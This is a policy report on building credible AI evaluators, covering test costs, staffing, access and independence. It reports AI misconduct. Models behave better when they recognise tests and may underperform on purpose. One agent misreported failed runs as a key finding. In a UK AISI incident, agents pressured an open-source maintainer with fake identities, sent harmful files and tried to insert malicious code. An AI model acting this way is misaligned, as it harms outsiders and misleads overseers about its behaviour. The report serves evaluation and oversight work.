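When a model can recognise tests, capability ratings suffer only modestly, because recognising a test does not give the model the answers, although it could in principle do badly on purpose. Ratings of behaviour are affected more. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 6% of real jobs and 6% of the tests it doesn't recognise, but in only 1% of the tests it does. If it recognises half the tests, its measured rate is 3.5%. If the next version behaves the same way but recognises 90% of tests, its measured rate falls to 1.5%. A rater would report that rule-breaking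 had more than halved, but customers would see no improvement.

Tests made from real work, such as the benefits offices' old files, should be harder for a model to tell apart from the job. But many behaviours matter only in unusual situations, which a rater has to stage. The alternative is to check what the model did in actual use, which requires access to private records and comes too late for the first customers. Until that check is done, a rater should describe a good result as good behaviour under test and give it less weight than an equally good result for accuracy.

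### From benchmarks to real work

A rating can accurately reflect a model's benchmark results and still mislead a buyer about how well the model will do a job. The research group Epoch AI tested this by giving AI models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and marking the output by hand against the standard it expects of employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models met this standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two models roughly tie on Epoch's index of many benchmarks.

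An average of 65% means that the work met 65% of the marking criteria on average, and those may have been the easy ones. It does not mean that the model can do 65% of the job. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran in the October round. The model set a limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was studying. A manager would have had to reject the report, however well it did on the other criteria.

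Easy marking and training for the test make models look better on benchmarks than they are. Hong and colleagues add that benchmarks often compare new models with old ones instead of with people, which has the same effect. Many benchmarks are also poorly made or documented. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch reviewed eight benchmarks, verified one, found three flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four.

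Epoch's own test had only 11 tasks in October, all from a single organisation, so a 17-point gap there may not appear elsewhere. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks from areas such as chip design, law and finance, but was weak at software engineering. GDPx deliberately leaves out government work, so a benefits office could learn little from it about decision letters. Testing on real work is an improvement over benchmarks, but the work has to be similar to the buyer's.

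The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of jobs. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* says the index contains 240 projects worth $144,000 in total, an average of $600 each. An agent succeeds on a project only if people judge its work to be at least as good as a paid professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026 Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, and in November Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2. Some of the rise up to July probably came from stronger tools, which the Center for AI Safety introduced along with the newer models.

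Buyers can't infer from this rapid progress which jobs are safe to hand over. The Center for AI Safety found that models were no less likely to succeed on projects that had taken a professional longer. Models could finish some digital art and coding projects in minutes but could not transcribe music. A rater therefore can't assume a model that can do a four-hour job can also do a one-hour job in the same office.

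Human marking is the main expense in tests like these, and replacing it is risky. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until its overall pass rate for four earlier models matched the human rate of about 3%. It then tried the judge on two newer models:

| Model | Success rate, human judges | Success rate, automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

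In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator, but the actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this. The automated judge still ranked the AI models roughly correctly, so a rater could use it to decide which ones humans should mark, but should not use it to set a grade that depends on a fixed threshold such as "fewer than 3% wrong".

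### Changes after the test

A developer can update a model without changing its name, and a customer may find out only when the output changes. The developer can also add a tool, such as web search, that makes the model better at some tasks but also opens a new way to attack it. Customers can sometimes choose a fixed version, but only until the developer withdraws it.

New versions with new names are easier to notice, but they come quickly. The table compares how long three models had been on the market with how long it took to publish an assessment. NIST gives the dates for the GLM models, Le Recul's *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* reports the September releases, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports the last launch.

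| Model and release date | Assessment | Next version |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, 16 June 2026 | CAISI, after 31 days | GLM-5.3, after 59 days |
| Fable 5.1, 1 September 2026 | Epoch AI, after about 52 days | Fable 5.2, after 69 days |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | Epoch AI, after about 50 days | GPT-6.2 Astra, after about 75 days |

Z.ai released a newer model four weeks after CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2, and Anthropic released a newer Fable model about two and a half weeks after Epoch published its result for Fable 5.1. But Epoch published its results for Fable 5.2 about a week after that model's release, presumably because it already had the tasks and marking criteria. A rater that keeps a test ready could be similarly quick, at least where marking does not take long.

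Tests go out of date as well. UK AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved almost all of the longest tasks in its set of short security tests, so it could no longer measure the limits of their abilities. Changing a test can also change the ranking. Le Recul reports that Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra by 66 to 61 on the old version of one leading index, but the two tied at 53 on the new version. Many comparisons still used the old scores. A label should therefore give the versions of both the test and the model.

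### Expiry dates, retesting and monitoring

An expiry date is simple, but no single period suits every kind of claim. An error rate, such as "Fewer than 3% of letters go out wrong", can stay true for years if the model, the staff and the law stay the same. A ranking, such as "The best of five models", becomes doubtful as soon as a sixth is released. With new models coming out about every ten weeks, a rater might let rankings expire after three months and error rates after a year.

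The rater also needs rules for retesting before the expiry date. Ten models with a new version every ten weeks would produce about 50 versions a year, so fully retesting each one would be a heavy burden. Instead, the rater could mark the old grade "earlier version" as soon as a new version appears, then run a short test of a few hundred cases. It would repeat the full test only if the results differ noticeably or the developer has added tools. A short test will miss rare, severe errors, so the rater should not carry over the old version's pass mark for those.

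The rater needs to check models regularly because developers can update them without notice. Suppose the rater marks 200 new letters a week from a model whose normal error rate is 5%, and investigates if it finds 16 or more errors. If the error rate doubles to 10%, the rater has about an 85% chance of noticing in any given week. If nothing changes, it will still have about two false alarms a year. The rater would have to mark more than 10,000 letters a year, so it would need software to do most of the marking and people to check a sample.

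A rater's own checks cannot detect changes inside a customer's office, such as reviewers having less time for each draft, so the customer has to monitor those. *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) examines how organisations do this, drawing on published research and three workshops that CAISI held with practitioners in 2025. It divides monitoring into six categories, which RadarFirst's *Why AI Incident Management Must Evolve* lists as functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. North's overworked reviewers would come under human factors.

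The report is more useful as a list of problems than as a set of instructions. Practitioners repeatedly asked for guidance on monitoring methods, so a rater can't simply require customers to follow an established procedure. According to a summary by the consultancy iason, it is hard to detect gradual changes in a model, find out which outputs were correct, and combine records from different systems. Cost, privacy and a shortage of skilled staff make all of this harder.

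Appeals undercount North's wrong letters, because some applicants accept a wrong refusal and few will complain about being paid too much. Checking 100 random letters a month would give a more accurate count. At North's usual error rate of 0.5%, the office would find about one wrong letter every two months. If overwork raised the rate to 2.5%, it would find about five in the same period, enough to ask for a retest long before a one-year grade expired.

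## What staff, money and facilities does a credible evaluator need?

A rater that checks letters every month, retests each new version and reads agents' records for signs of cheating needs a permanent staff. For office work, most of the money would probably go to staff rather than computers, and many of those staff would not be AI specialists.

### The skills

Machine learning engineers connect each model to the test, write its instructions, supply its tools and work out whether a failure came from the model or from a broken set-up. Statisticians decide how many cases to test, calculate margins of error and check that graders agree. These jobs also involve research. In July 2025 alone, the AI Security Institute published a framework for checking AI judges and a protocol for elicitation experiments.

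Each task needs its own subject experts to write the answer keys and mark the answers, such as caseworkers for benefits letters and lawyers for contracts. No rater could employ experts in everything. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues suggest in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that an auditor without enough expertise should subcontract or join a consortium. CAISI already gets some expertise from outside through a partnership with Scale AI, which released a chemistry benchmark, DualChem, to help government agencies judge the risks of using models in that field (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026).

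Security staff protect the held-out cases and the personal files they are based on, and control what an agent can access during a test. The rater also needs people who know the workplaces where the AI will be used. They could tell the engineers that reviewers get four minutes per draft, or that nobody uses the official template. A rater can easily overlook these people because the test will run and produce a score without them.

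### CAISI and UK AISI compared

Published budget figures for CAISI and UK AISI seem to disagree. An Associated Press story carried by ABC News puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts it at about $15 million this year and says UK AISI has almost six times as much.

The $10 million is CAISI's yearly appropriation from Congress. Transformer reaches $15 million by adding half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which CAISI receives over two years. UK AISI reports funding of £66 million per financial year. That is $88 million at the exchange rate used in The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), about $1.33 to the pound. It is 5.9 times the $15 million, so Transformer's ratio fits well, and 8.8 times the $10 million, so the Associated Press's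 ratio is slightly low.

The New York Times also reports £360 million of government backing for UK AISI. This would cover more than five years at the current rate, so it isn't comparable to CAISI's money for a single year. $10 million is the better estimate of what CAISI can count on for a permanent ratings programme, because the loan covers only two years.

Both budgets pay for more than testing. UK AISI also researches ways to make AI safer and can award more than £15 million in grants to outside researchers, but it lists its computing separately from the £66 million. It has priority access to British public computing programmes worth over £1.5 billion, which it shares with other users.

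| | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly funding | $10 million, or about $15 million with the loan | £66 million (about $88 million) |
| Staff | Less than a third as many as UK AISI | More than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations |
| Published work | Comparisons of named models; guidance on benchmarks, statistics and monitoring | Tests of capabilities and safeguards; research on how to evaluate models |
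| Influence | Briefings to officials, with little apparent effect on recent decisions about models | Close links to the prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Centre |
| General power to make developers act | None | None |

CAISI has published a lot for its size, and its comparisons of named models are closer to ratings than most of UK AISI's work. But UK AISI seems to have had more effect on the models. Transformer points out that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. This evidence is imperfect because CAISI may have reported weaknesses privately. UK AISI also keeps much of its research private.

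UK AISI can also work quickly. It released its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, and its testers got past the safeguards on a new OpenAI chatbot in about six hours. Money explains only part of the difference in influence between UK AISI and CAISI. UK AISI's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister. CAISI tested Anthropic's models shortly before the US government restricted them, but apparently had little say in the decision.

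### Why hiring is difficult

Apart from senior leaders, UK AISI's staff earn at most £145,000 a year, or about $195,000. The New York Times reports that many of them turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. American agencies also struggle to match AI companies' pay. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, says that new PhDs who join AI companies often earn twice the pay cap for most government workers, and that senior researchers earn five times the cap or more.

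Some researchers will accept less money for more freedom. FAS notes that senior people have sought university jobs at far lower pay to choose their own research. CAISI could once offer them the chance to publish assessments of the newest models, but the June 2026 order to stop publishing made that offer much weaker.

People who come for a limited "tour of duty" also leave, and each departure matters more in a small team. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) describes a plan to move three senior CAISI officials. Transformer's comparison implies that CAISI has roughly 30 staff, so three would be about a tenth of them. CAISI has also lost two directors in the same year.

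New institutions are especially vulnerable to cuts. In February 2025, news outlets reported that the Trump administration planned to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. The plan targeted people still on probation, typically in their first year (Meyer, 2025, *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*). Most of the staff at NIST's AI institute were on probation because the institute was new. The institute survived, but a ratings programme would run the same risk in its first year.

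Some work also requires security clearances. FAS gives the example of checking whether a model could leak particular secret data. Clearances can take months, and a good candidate may accept another job in the meantime.

A body that rates office tasks would find hiring easier. AI companies are not competing for benefits caseworkers with offers worth millions, and marking a decision letter does not require a security clearance. The shortage would mainly affect its engineers and security staff.

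### The cost of rating 20 models on 10 tasks

Suppose a rater tests 20 models on 10 office tasks, which makes 200 combinations. Each model gets a new version about every ten weeks, so each combination needs a full test at the start of the year and four short retests later. If one retest in four shows a change large enough to require another full test, the rater runs 400 full tests and 800 short ones a year.

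In a full test, the model attempts 400 cases five times each. It also attempts another 3,000 cases once each, which evaluators use to look for severe errors. In a short test, it attempts 300 cases once each. Across all tests, models produce 2.24 million answers a year.

Experts mark 400 answers from each full test and 100 from each short one, while software and AI judges mark the rest. A second expert repeats a tenth of the human marking to check whether the graders agree. Together, this comes to 264,000 expert markings, which take 44,000 hours at ten minutes each. Experts also write answer keys for 1,600 new cases per task, which takes another 8,000 hours at half an hour per case. Software takes the answers for the severe-error cases from existing records.

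Engineers spend two days on each full test and half a day on each short one. With a full-time job counted as 200 days, or 1,600 hours, a year, this work takes six people. Another four maintain the testing software.

| Item | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Subject experts | 52,000 hours at $100 | $5.2 million |
| Engineers | 10 people | $2.5 million |
| Statisticians | 4 people | $1.0 million |
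| Security staff | 5 people | $1.25 million |
| Workplace specialists | 10 people, one for each task | $2.5 million |
| Managers, lawyers and editors | 10 people | $2.5 million |
| Use of the models and AI judges | 2.24 million answers at $1 | $2.2 million |
| Offices, secure storage and travel | Fixed amount | $3.0 million |
| **Total** | **About 72 full-time jobs** | **About $20 million** |

This estimate assumes that each staff member except the subject experts costs $250,000 a year, including benefits. The total is twice CAISI's appropriation but less than a quarter of UK AISI's budget. Without retests, the programme would still cost about $14 million, because the rater would need most of the same permanent staff.

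The estimate depends heavily on the type of work. If each answer took an hour to mark, as a long legal memo might, the total would rise to about $42 million. If each answer cost $26.54 to produce, as Fable 5.2's did on the Artificial Analysis index, the total would be about $77 million. The estimate leaves out uplift studies and the time offices would spend helping to measure their own reviewers.

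Long agent tasks can cost far more. The Decoder reports UK AISI's finding that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on a one-hour task and billions on a one-week task. At $5 per million tokens, a billion tokens cost $5,000, so five attempts at each of 400 week-long tasks would cost $10 million per model. In *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?*, the blogger Bowley roughly estimates that UK AISI's 32-step simulated attack costs a little under $1,000 per attempt, or $2,900 to $3,500 per success.

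A low limit on computing would save money, but UK AISI warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). It found in its hacking tests that newer models gained more from a larger computing budget than older ones did, so a limit that was high enough to test last year's models may be too low for this year's.

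More computing does not always help, though. On HealthBench, a set of medical tasks, every model stopped improving before it reached the standard computing limit. UK AISI found that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running the code it has written. A model has no similar way to check whether an applicant will understand a letter, so a higher limit would probably make little difference there.

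The rater could also cut costs by starting with light tests, as France's institute suggests, and then skipping the full test for models that no buyer would choose.

### Proposals for a larger American evaluator

The simplest proposal is to give CAISI more money. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to put the center into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer reports that the bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million, the most that House rules allowed the committee to propose. On the assumptions above, a ratings programme would use all of it, leaving nothing for CAISI's existing work. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million, but its sponsors had not introduced it when Transformer wrote.

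FAS proposes a National AI Laboratory, set up as a federally funded research and development center, meaning the government would pay for it and set its goals while an outside organisation ran it. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the California Institute of Technology manages, works this way. Such a center can avoid federal hiring rules and offer more competitive pay. FAS wants the laboratory to develop evaluations that predict how well models do real work and to help write purchasing guidelines for agencies, both of which would be useful to a rater.

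FAS says a prototype with dozens of researchers and support staff might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. It compares the full laboratory to the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and costs $130 million a year. That is roughly $186,000 per person for salaries, offices and computers, which is less than the top salary for ordinary staff at UK AISI. A laboratory that competed with AI companies on pay would have to be much smaller than 700 people or cost far more than $130 million a year.

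Recent centers of this kind have taken about 18 months to set up, long enough for a model to go through seven or eight versions. The laboratory would also depend on Congress for steady funding. FAS acknowledges other problems at existing centers, including work that expands beyond the original mission and doubts about whether agencies consider alternatives before renewing contracts. Critics complained of micromanagement when the Department of Energy increased oversight of its centers.

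The laboratory could not replace CAISI, because federal rules require the sponsoring department to have enough expertise to judge the laboratory's work, and FAS wants CAISI to help oversee it. FAS also discusses a charitable foundation that could raise private money and pay for fellowships at NIST, but says it would not provide lasting capacity on the scale needed. For ratings of office tasks, expanding CAISI and hiring subject experts on contract would probably be quicker than setting up a laboratory. The case for a laboratory is stronger if the government also wants fundamental research on how to measure AI.

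### Computers, isolated environments and classified rooms

To run an open-weight model privately, a rater needs specialised processors, owned or rented. FAS expects a laboratory that tests existing models to spend millions of dollars a year on computing. This is far less than the tens or hundreds of millions it can cost to train a large model from scratch.

To test agents, an evaluator needs sandboxes, which are environments isolated from its other computers. The evaluator can set up imitation email accounts, files and websites in a sandbox, so that an agent can make mistakes without affecting anyone.

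Tests that involve state secrets, such as some tests of weapons knowledge, also need rooms and computers approved for classified work, but few tests of office tasks do. If one institution did both kinds of testing, it would make sense to keep the staff and systems separate, so that officials did not have to check every grade on benefits work for secrets before publishing it.

### When a test affects real people

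On 28 July 2026, security staff at the UK AI Security Institute noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. They found that an AI agent had tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. According to the institute's *Incident Report*, staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

UK AISI compared two simulated networks by having seven models try to break into them, over 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

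In the most serious case, Mythos 5 researched the project's maintainers and created fake identities to press one of them to approve its code, but the maintainer refused. The agent also sent people messages, some with harmful files. One agent left public notes offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and no agent broke out of its sandbox. It had also switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full ability, and had not told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules, but agents also misbehaved when their instructions were correct. UK AISI found no resulting harm and said it could not yet tell when an agent understood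 its actions were real.

Staff responded quickly once they knew, but the unsanctioned actions had begun three days earlier, on 25 July. UK AISI was not monitoring the test as it ran, so the alert came from its general security monitoring. More money would not necessarily have prevented this, since UK AISI is already one of the best-funded evaluators in the world. That same month, UK AISI had published a study in which its engineers used leading models to look for misconfigurations in its research platform. But the open internet connection was intentional, so a search for mistakes might well have missed it.

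Developers' own tests have caused similar incidents, and Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its past runs after OpenAI disclosed one. In October 2026, NIST's CAISI published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* with the National Security Agency and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. The guidance sets out ten voluntary practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Several address what went wrong in the British test.

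| In UK AISI's test | What the guidance recommends |
|---|---|
| Agents could reach the open internet | Allow only approved addresses where possible, through a monitored gateway |
| The instructions did not rule out deceiving real people | State the scope of the task and its limits |
| Agents reused accounts that another agent had left | Use single-use systems and restrict communication between agents |
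| General monitoring raised the alarm after three days | Watch for unexpected activity and have ways to stop agents quickly |

The guidance also tells evaluators to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses often, and to practise their response with drills. It covers near misses as well as incidents, so an evaluator would investigate an agent that tried to contact a stranger and failed only because the connection happened to be down.

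UK AISI has drawn similar lessons. It now requires staff to justify internet access for each test and is introducing live monitoring and extra checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route. The American guidance leaves some work for later, including a scale for incident severity. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) also lists clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users as future work.

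The staff, money and facilities an evaluator needs depend on what the system can do. A model that reads a benefits file and drafts a letter cannot contact anyone, so the main danger is a leak of personal data. If the same system could send emails or make payments, the evaluator would need dummy accounts, a closed network and someone to watch the test.

### Capacity in other countries

Most other governments have less to build on. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, which excludes the United States and China, finds evaluation bodies in eleven of the twenty. Only the European Union's AI Office has the power to act on its findings. The survey counts laws, policies and institutions rather than engineers or computers, so it is a limited guide to who could run a large test.

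Governments are generally creating evaluators before they require developers to accept testing. The UK, Japan and Canada test models mainly by agreement with companies. Canada plans to expand its institute, and the European Commission has promised to fund an evaluation capacity by 2027. Its AI Office already buys outside help, including from METR, which advises it on assessing the risk that people lose control of an AI system.

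Singapore and India publish methods for voluntary use. Singapore's methods include a starter kit for testing applications built on language models, which would be useful to a small rater. In Australia, New South Wales requires its own agencies to use an assessment framework that includes a question about whether staff can shut a system down.

Japan's government purchasing rules come closest to a rating for a particular use. They require suppliers to complete check sheets, test a system before release, and verify it again after a major update to the model. The rules bind only companies that sell to the government, and the check sheets do not compare products. But they make suppliers responsible for retesting, which would account for more than a quarter of the cost of the programme estimated above.

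Countries could share some of that cost, though less for tests of benefits letters than for tests of hacking. Different countries can use the same simulated computer network, but a benefits letter has to follow local law and be clear to local readers. A small country could write cases and marking guides for its own benefit rules and pay a larger institute to run the models.

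## How can the evaluator get access and stay independent of the companies it tests?

A rater with enough staff and money still needs access to the models. Anyone can download an open-weight model, but the developer of a closed model decides who may use it and on what terms. An ordinary paid account is enough to test how well a model drafts North's benefits letters. To find out how much the same model could help someone make a chemical weapon, the rater would have to ask the developer to turn off the model's refusals.

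### Levels of access

| Access | What it lets an evaluator do | Ratings it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Public service | Use the product that customers get | Accuracy, reliability and cost on ordinary tasks; how well safeguards work in the product on sale |
| Service with safeguards removed | Get answers to requests that the public version refuses | The most the model can do in areas such as hacking and chemistry |
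| Pre-release version | Start testing before launch | A grade that is ready on launch day |
| Internal workings | Study and alter the trained model itself | Whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test; how easily someone could strip out its safeguards |
| Training records | Search the training data for test questions | Whether a high score reflects ability or memory |

For most office tasks, the developer's public service is both the best version to test and the easiest to get. A version without safeguards, or one from a month before launch, is not the product an office would buy. A grade based on a pre-release version holds only if the developer sells that same version, so the evaluator should repeat a short test after launch.

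The public service is much less useful for measuring danger. If a model could correctly answer 100 hazardous chemistry questions but refuses 90 of them, it scores 10%, even though a criminal who found a way past the refusals would get the other 90 answers.

Access to a model's internal workings helps most with ratings of behaviour. Researchers can sometimes find internal activity that correlates with the model recognising a test, suppress it, and see whether the model then breaks more rules. These methods are still experimental, so a rater could use them to question a good rating but not yet to award one.

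An evaluator who downloads an open-weight model gets everything in the table except early access and training records. CAISI could therefore run DeepSeek V4 however it liked but could not establish whether DeepSeek had trained it on public test questions. Adan and colleagues draw on AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations that sets open-ended queries as the minimum and access to internal workings as the ideal. It also calls for evaluators to have enough time and computing power, and the freedom to choose their methods and present their results.

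### What CAISI's agreements cover

CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company would provide access to major new models before and after release, and the institute would suggest safety improvements. In May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It also renegotiated the older agreements to reflect instructions from the Commerce Secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan.

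NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with reduced or no safeguards. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and some testing can happen in classified environments. The announcement does not mention access to internal workings or training records.

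Neither announcement includes the text of an agreement, so outsiders cannot learn from them how long CAISI gets with each model, whether a company can veto publication, or what changed in the renegotiation. The White House finalised a separate framework for voluntary testing in August 2026 but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that officials later declined to produce key documents about the framework, despite an agreement reached with a nonprofit after a freedom-of-information lawsuit.

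A company that disliked a result could send its next model late, leave the safeguards on, allow a week for testing instead of a month, or stop taking part. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* points out that breaking a voluntary memorandum, unlike breaking a state law, carries no penalty. Leaving would still be risky, because it would look bad and because the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, also controls exports of advanced technology.

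### Why most published assessments are of Chinese models

NIST's list of the center's recent work has assessments of four individual models, all from Chinese companies: DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. In late 2024, under its original name, the center also published tests of two American models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which it conducted jointly with its British counterpart.

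CAISI can test Chinese open-weight models without anyone's permission and cannot lose access to them by publishing a poor result. This makes them convenient to write about, but it does not explain why CAISI publishes so little about the American models it has already tested. Its mandate is a better explanation, because one of its duties is to compare American systems with those of adversaries. Security may be another reason, since a detailed account of what a model can do without its safeguards could help attackers. Companies would also object to publicity about unreleased products.

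None of this requires complete silence, though, since UK AISI has published findings on Anthropic's Mythos. CAISI's silence therefore looks like a choice, but it is unclear whether CAISI, its superiors or the companies made it. Critics reacting to CAISI's new reporting line to the White House told ABC News that officials might mute the center's findings in deference to the technology industry, but they offered no example of a changed report.

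American models appear in these assessments for comparison. CAISI named them in its reports on DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2, so a buyer can look up how GPT-5.5 did. The joint assessment of Kimi K3, published later in July, did not name the leading American models. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives their average score as 76.2%, compared with 32.2% for Kimi K3. The scores are good evidence that Kimi K3 was behind, but they don't help a buyer choose between two American products.

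Limited access probably also explains why the evaluators ran fewer tests than usual on Kimi K3. According to UK AISI and CAISI, Moonshot launched the model on 16 July and planned to release the weights by 27 July. The evaluators published before then, and UK AISI planned to run its standard tests once it could download the model.

### How a developer could influence its grade

An evaluator who needs a company's goodwill to keep getting access may avoid or soften unfavorable findings without being asked. Adan and colleagues cite research on this pressure. In the twelve African evaluation projects they studied, teams that designed their own tests but did not control the computing, data or model access never achieved more than partial independence. This is partly true by definition, because Adan and colleagues count being able to continue without a provider's approval as part of independence.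 The teams were vulnerable, but the result doesn't show that their findings were biased.

Private evaluators have the same difficulty. METR, for example, receives computing credits and early access from AI companies it works with, according to Tech Policy Press.

Staff can also bring loyalties with them, since many of the people best qualified to test leading models have worked for the companies that make them. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, became CAISI's director in spring 2026 and was pushed out after four days. A former employee may go easy on old colleagues, or be unusually hard on them to prove a point. Moves from the evaluator to a company are harder to police, because testers don't have to declare that they hope to make one. A tester who hopes to join OpenAI at several times the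 pay has a reason not to annoy the company.

Companies may also see their results before publication. Early access provides much of the value of safety testing, because a developer can fix faults before releasing a model. When the test is used for grading, however, the developer can use the results to prepare the model for the same questions. Suppose a model gets 20 of 400 letters wrong and the developer learns which ones. The developer could correct those 20, and the model would then score 100% on the same letters but might still get 18 wrong out of 400 new ones. A company that knows its grade early can also argue for gentler wording, or publish a flattering benchmark the day before the grade is released.

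The Commerce Secretary has made CAISI the industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing, research and best practice in commercial AI, a role that Tech Policy Press contrasts with that of an independent evaluator. A director who needs five companies to cooperate will find it awkward to publish poor grades for two of them. OpenAI has also urged policymakers to give the center more money and support, ABC News reports. OpenAI may simply want competent testers, but an agency that needs allies in a budget fight has another reason to avoid offending them.

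The companies also help create the tests. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes a plan to develop shared frameworks, datasets and workflows with CAISI and NIST for assessing risks in advanced AI. This could produce better tests than officials would write alone. But if CAISI used one of those datasets to grade models, Microsoft would know its contents and rival companies might not.

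### DualChem

Contractors can have conflicts of interest too. Scale AI released the chemistry benchmark DualChem on 28 October 2026, as the first result of a research agreement it signed with CAISI in February 2025. The answers to its 600 questions could serve either legitimate research or harm. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) reports that more than 30 models averaged about 50% and the best scored about 67%. People with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% on their own and 48% with a model's help. The models often identified a question as risky and answered it anyway.

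The government chose chemistry as the subject, according to FedScoop, and its experts helped define the test's scope and question types. But Scale announced the results and would like to build similar tests in other fields.

Scale also has close ties to developers. It sells data for training AI models, and in June 2025 Meta, which makes its own models, bought 49% of the company for about $14 billion and hired its founder. Scale has access to DualChem's questions, which are kept secret from the public. There is no sign that it has leaked a question or favoured a customer, but CAISI would struggle to prove to Meta's competitors that it hasn't. CAISI could commission a second set of questions from someone else, keep them to itself, and check whether any model does suspiciously better on Scale's set.

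A more basic weakness of the partnership's original plan was that developers could take the tests with Scale AI and choose whether to share the results with the government, according to Scale's February 2025 announcement. Suppose a developer tests five versions of a model, each with a true accuracy of 90%, on 300 questions. By luck alone, the best of the five would score about 92% on average, and the developer could share only that score.

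### The case for close contact

Microsoft argues that testing for national security risks has to be collaborative, because agencies understand the threats and companies understand how their systems work at scale. NIST provided some evidence for this in September 2025, when it reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had described concrete security improvements they made after tests by CAISI and UK AISI. A developer can also point out a bad set-up before it produces a misleading score. For example, a prompt from Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, raised the model's mathematics scores.

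Close contact does not always keep an evaluator quiet, either. UK AISI works with Anthropic, yet its incident report named Mythos 5.

These advantages are large when testing for dangerous capabilities, because a fault found after release may be found too late. Grading benefits letters gains little from them, since an office can wait two weeks for a grade and caseworkers know better than any AI company what a good letter contains. A public body that did both could use separate teams, one negotiating access to test for dangers and the other buying ordinary accounts to grade office work.

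### Buying access and protecting testers

A team that buys its own access owes the developer nothing beyond payment. Running the models and AI judges takes up only about a tenth of the budget in the ratings programme costed earlier, so free credits from developers would save too little to be worth the obligation.

The team should also use some anonymous accounts, because a developer could give a known tester more computing per answer than other customers get. To check for this, the team could run the same 400 letters through a declared account and an anonymous one. If the declared account scored 95% and the anonymous one 90%, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in a hundred.

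Terms of service are a weak point in this approach, because a developer may forbid customers to probe its safeguards or close an account that it suspects of doing so. Adan and colleagues note that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats, which has led to calls for legal protection for evaluators, known as a "safe harbour". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) supports safe harbours for outside evaluators and protection for whistleblowers.

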